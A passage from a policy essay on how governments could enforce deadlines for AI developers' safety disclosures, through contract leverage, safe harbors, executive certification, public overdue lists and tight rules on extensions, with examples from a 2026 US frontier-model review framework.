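A government could refuse to buy from developers with overdue documents. Losing large public contracts could cost a developer far more than a state fine. But only a few companies make frontier models, so an agency that relies on one of these models may be unwilling to give it up, and the developer will know this.

Cutting off a supplier also hurts its users. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026, showing customers without warning that the government could switch off a service they depended on. A milder rule would keep existing services running but withhold new contracts, or part of the payment, until the company published the documentation. The NIH took a similar approach when it decided to withhold grant payments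 over missing papers.

The law could instead take away a safe harbor, which protects companies from certain legal claims if they meet set conditions. The Illinois bill, in the version published by the Illinois General Assembly, has a similar provision. A developer can choose to follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's rules, but it violates the state act if it then fails to meet that standard.

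A safe harbor deters lateness only if the protection is worth having. A company loses little by forfeiting it if few people can bring a claim, as in Illinois, where private citizens have no right to sue under the state's act. But generous protection could stop people from suing over serious injuries in return for little more than the company filing its documents on time. One compromise would be to protect companies that meet the deadline from penalties for honest mistakes in their documents, but not from claims by people their models have harmed.

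Another option is to require a named executive to certify every year that the company has registered all its models and published every document that was due. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison. Personal liability may motivate a manager who would regard a $1 million corporate fine as a minor expense.

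The chief executive should sign the certificate, and it should cover simple facts, mainly the list of models and the dates. If it covered every test result, critics could object that no executive can check them all, so companies would either pick a junior scapegoat to sign or have lawyers make every document vaguer. The certificate would prevent concealment more reliably than delay, because an executive could admit that a document was late without signing anything false.

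The easiest remedy is a public list of overdue documents, giving the model, due date and number of days overdue for each. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for disclosures about training data, which would make such a list simple to produce.

Naming late organizations has a mixed record, and in clinical trials it did not lead to continued improvement in on-time reporting. A public list of late disclosures would also miss any model the developer failed to register. But the list would give the attorney general ready-made evidence and let business customers require on-time disclosure in their contracts. Both would give developers more reason to meet the deadline without a new fine.

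### Keeping extensions short

Even a strong penalty has little effect if a developer can easily get more time. The US government's review of new models in 2026 shows that a time limit can sound precise without fixing how long the delay will actually be.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that such reviews are reasonable in principle but objects that the White House planned to keep the framework secret and that the process had already been running for eight weeks without published criteria or timelines.

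She argues that the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 exposed three gaps in the 30-day limit: nobody had defined when the period started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out. Her article is an opinion piece, and officials may have had private rules, but those wouldn't have helped developers or customers who couldn't see them to plan.

Suppose a company gives the government a model on 1 June. Officials ask for more information, and the company supplies it on 20 June. The 30-day review ends on 1 July if the count starts at first access, but on 20 July if it starts when the file is complete. If another question restarts the count and the company answers on 25 July, the review ends on 24 August, after 84 days, and officials can still say they met the 30-day limit.

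De Mooy proposes a maximum period after which the company may release the model, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. She wants officials to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited further delay, and to explain each choice in writing. She also wants the government to publish each year how many models it reviewed and how long each review took.

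A disclosure rule could set similar limits on deadline extensions. The grounds should be narrow, such as a security flaw the developer is still fixing. "Commercial sensitivity" would be too broad, since almost any unpublished document is commercially sensitive to some degree.

To postpone publication, a developer should have to prove that publishing on the due date would cause a specific harm, and that the harm will have passed by the new date. If it can't show that the harm will have passed, it needs a redaction, because a later date wouldn't help. A shortage of reviewers shouldn't justify a delay, because companies would then have a reason to employ too few.

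Each document should get at most one extension, with a fixed maximum length. The agency should announce the extension on the day it grants it, stating which document it covers, the general reason and the new deadline. De Mooy suggests a public log of extensions for officials who miss their own reporting duties, and the same kind of log would work for developers. If a model's existence were secret, its entry could use a code number until the company announced the model.

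The rule also has to specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer a request for an extension in time. If silence counts as approval, a backlog at the agency gives every applicant the delay it asked for. Treating silence as refusal gives developers a reason to apply early and send complete evidence. With a 90-day lag, for instance, a developer might have to apply by day 60 and the agency to decide by day 75. If the agency didn't answer, the document would still be due on day 90. A 30-day extension would move the deadline to day 120.

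An overworked agency would then refuse some good applications because it didn't decide them in time. The harm should be limited if passages with a confirmed security risk stay sealed while the rest of the document is published. The agency should also have to report each missed decision to the legislature, which could give it more staff or change the rule.
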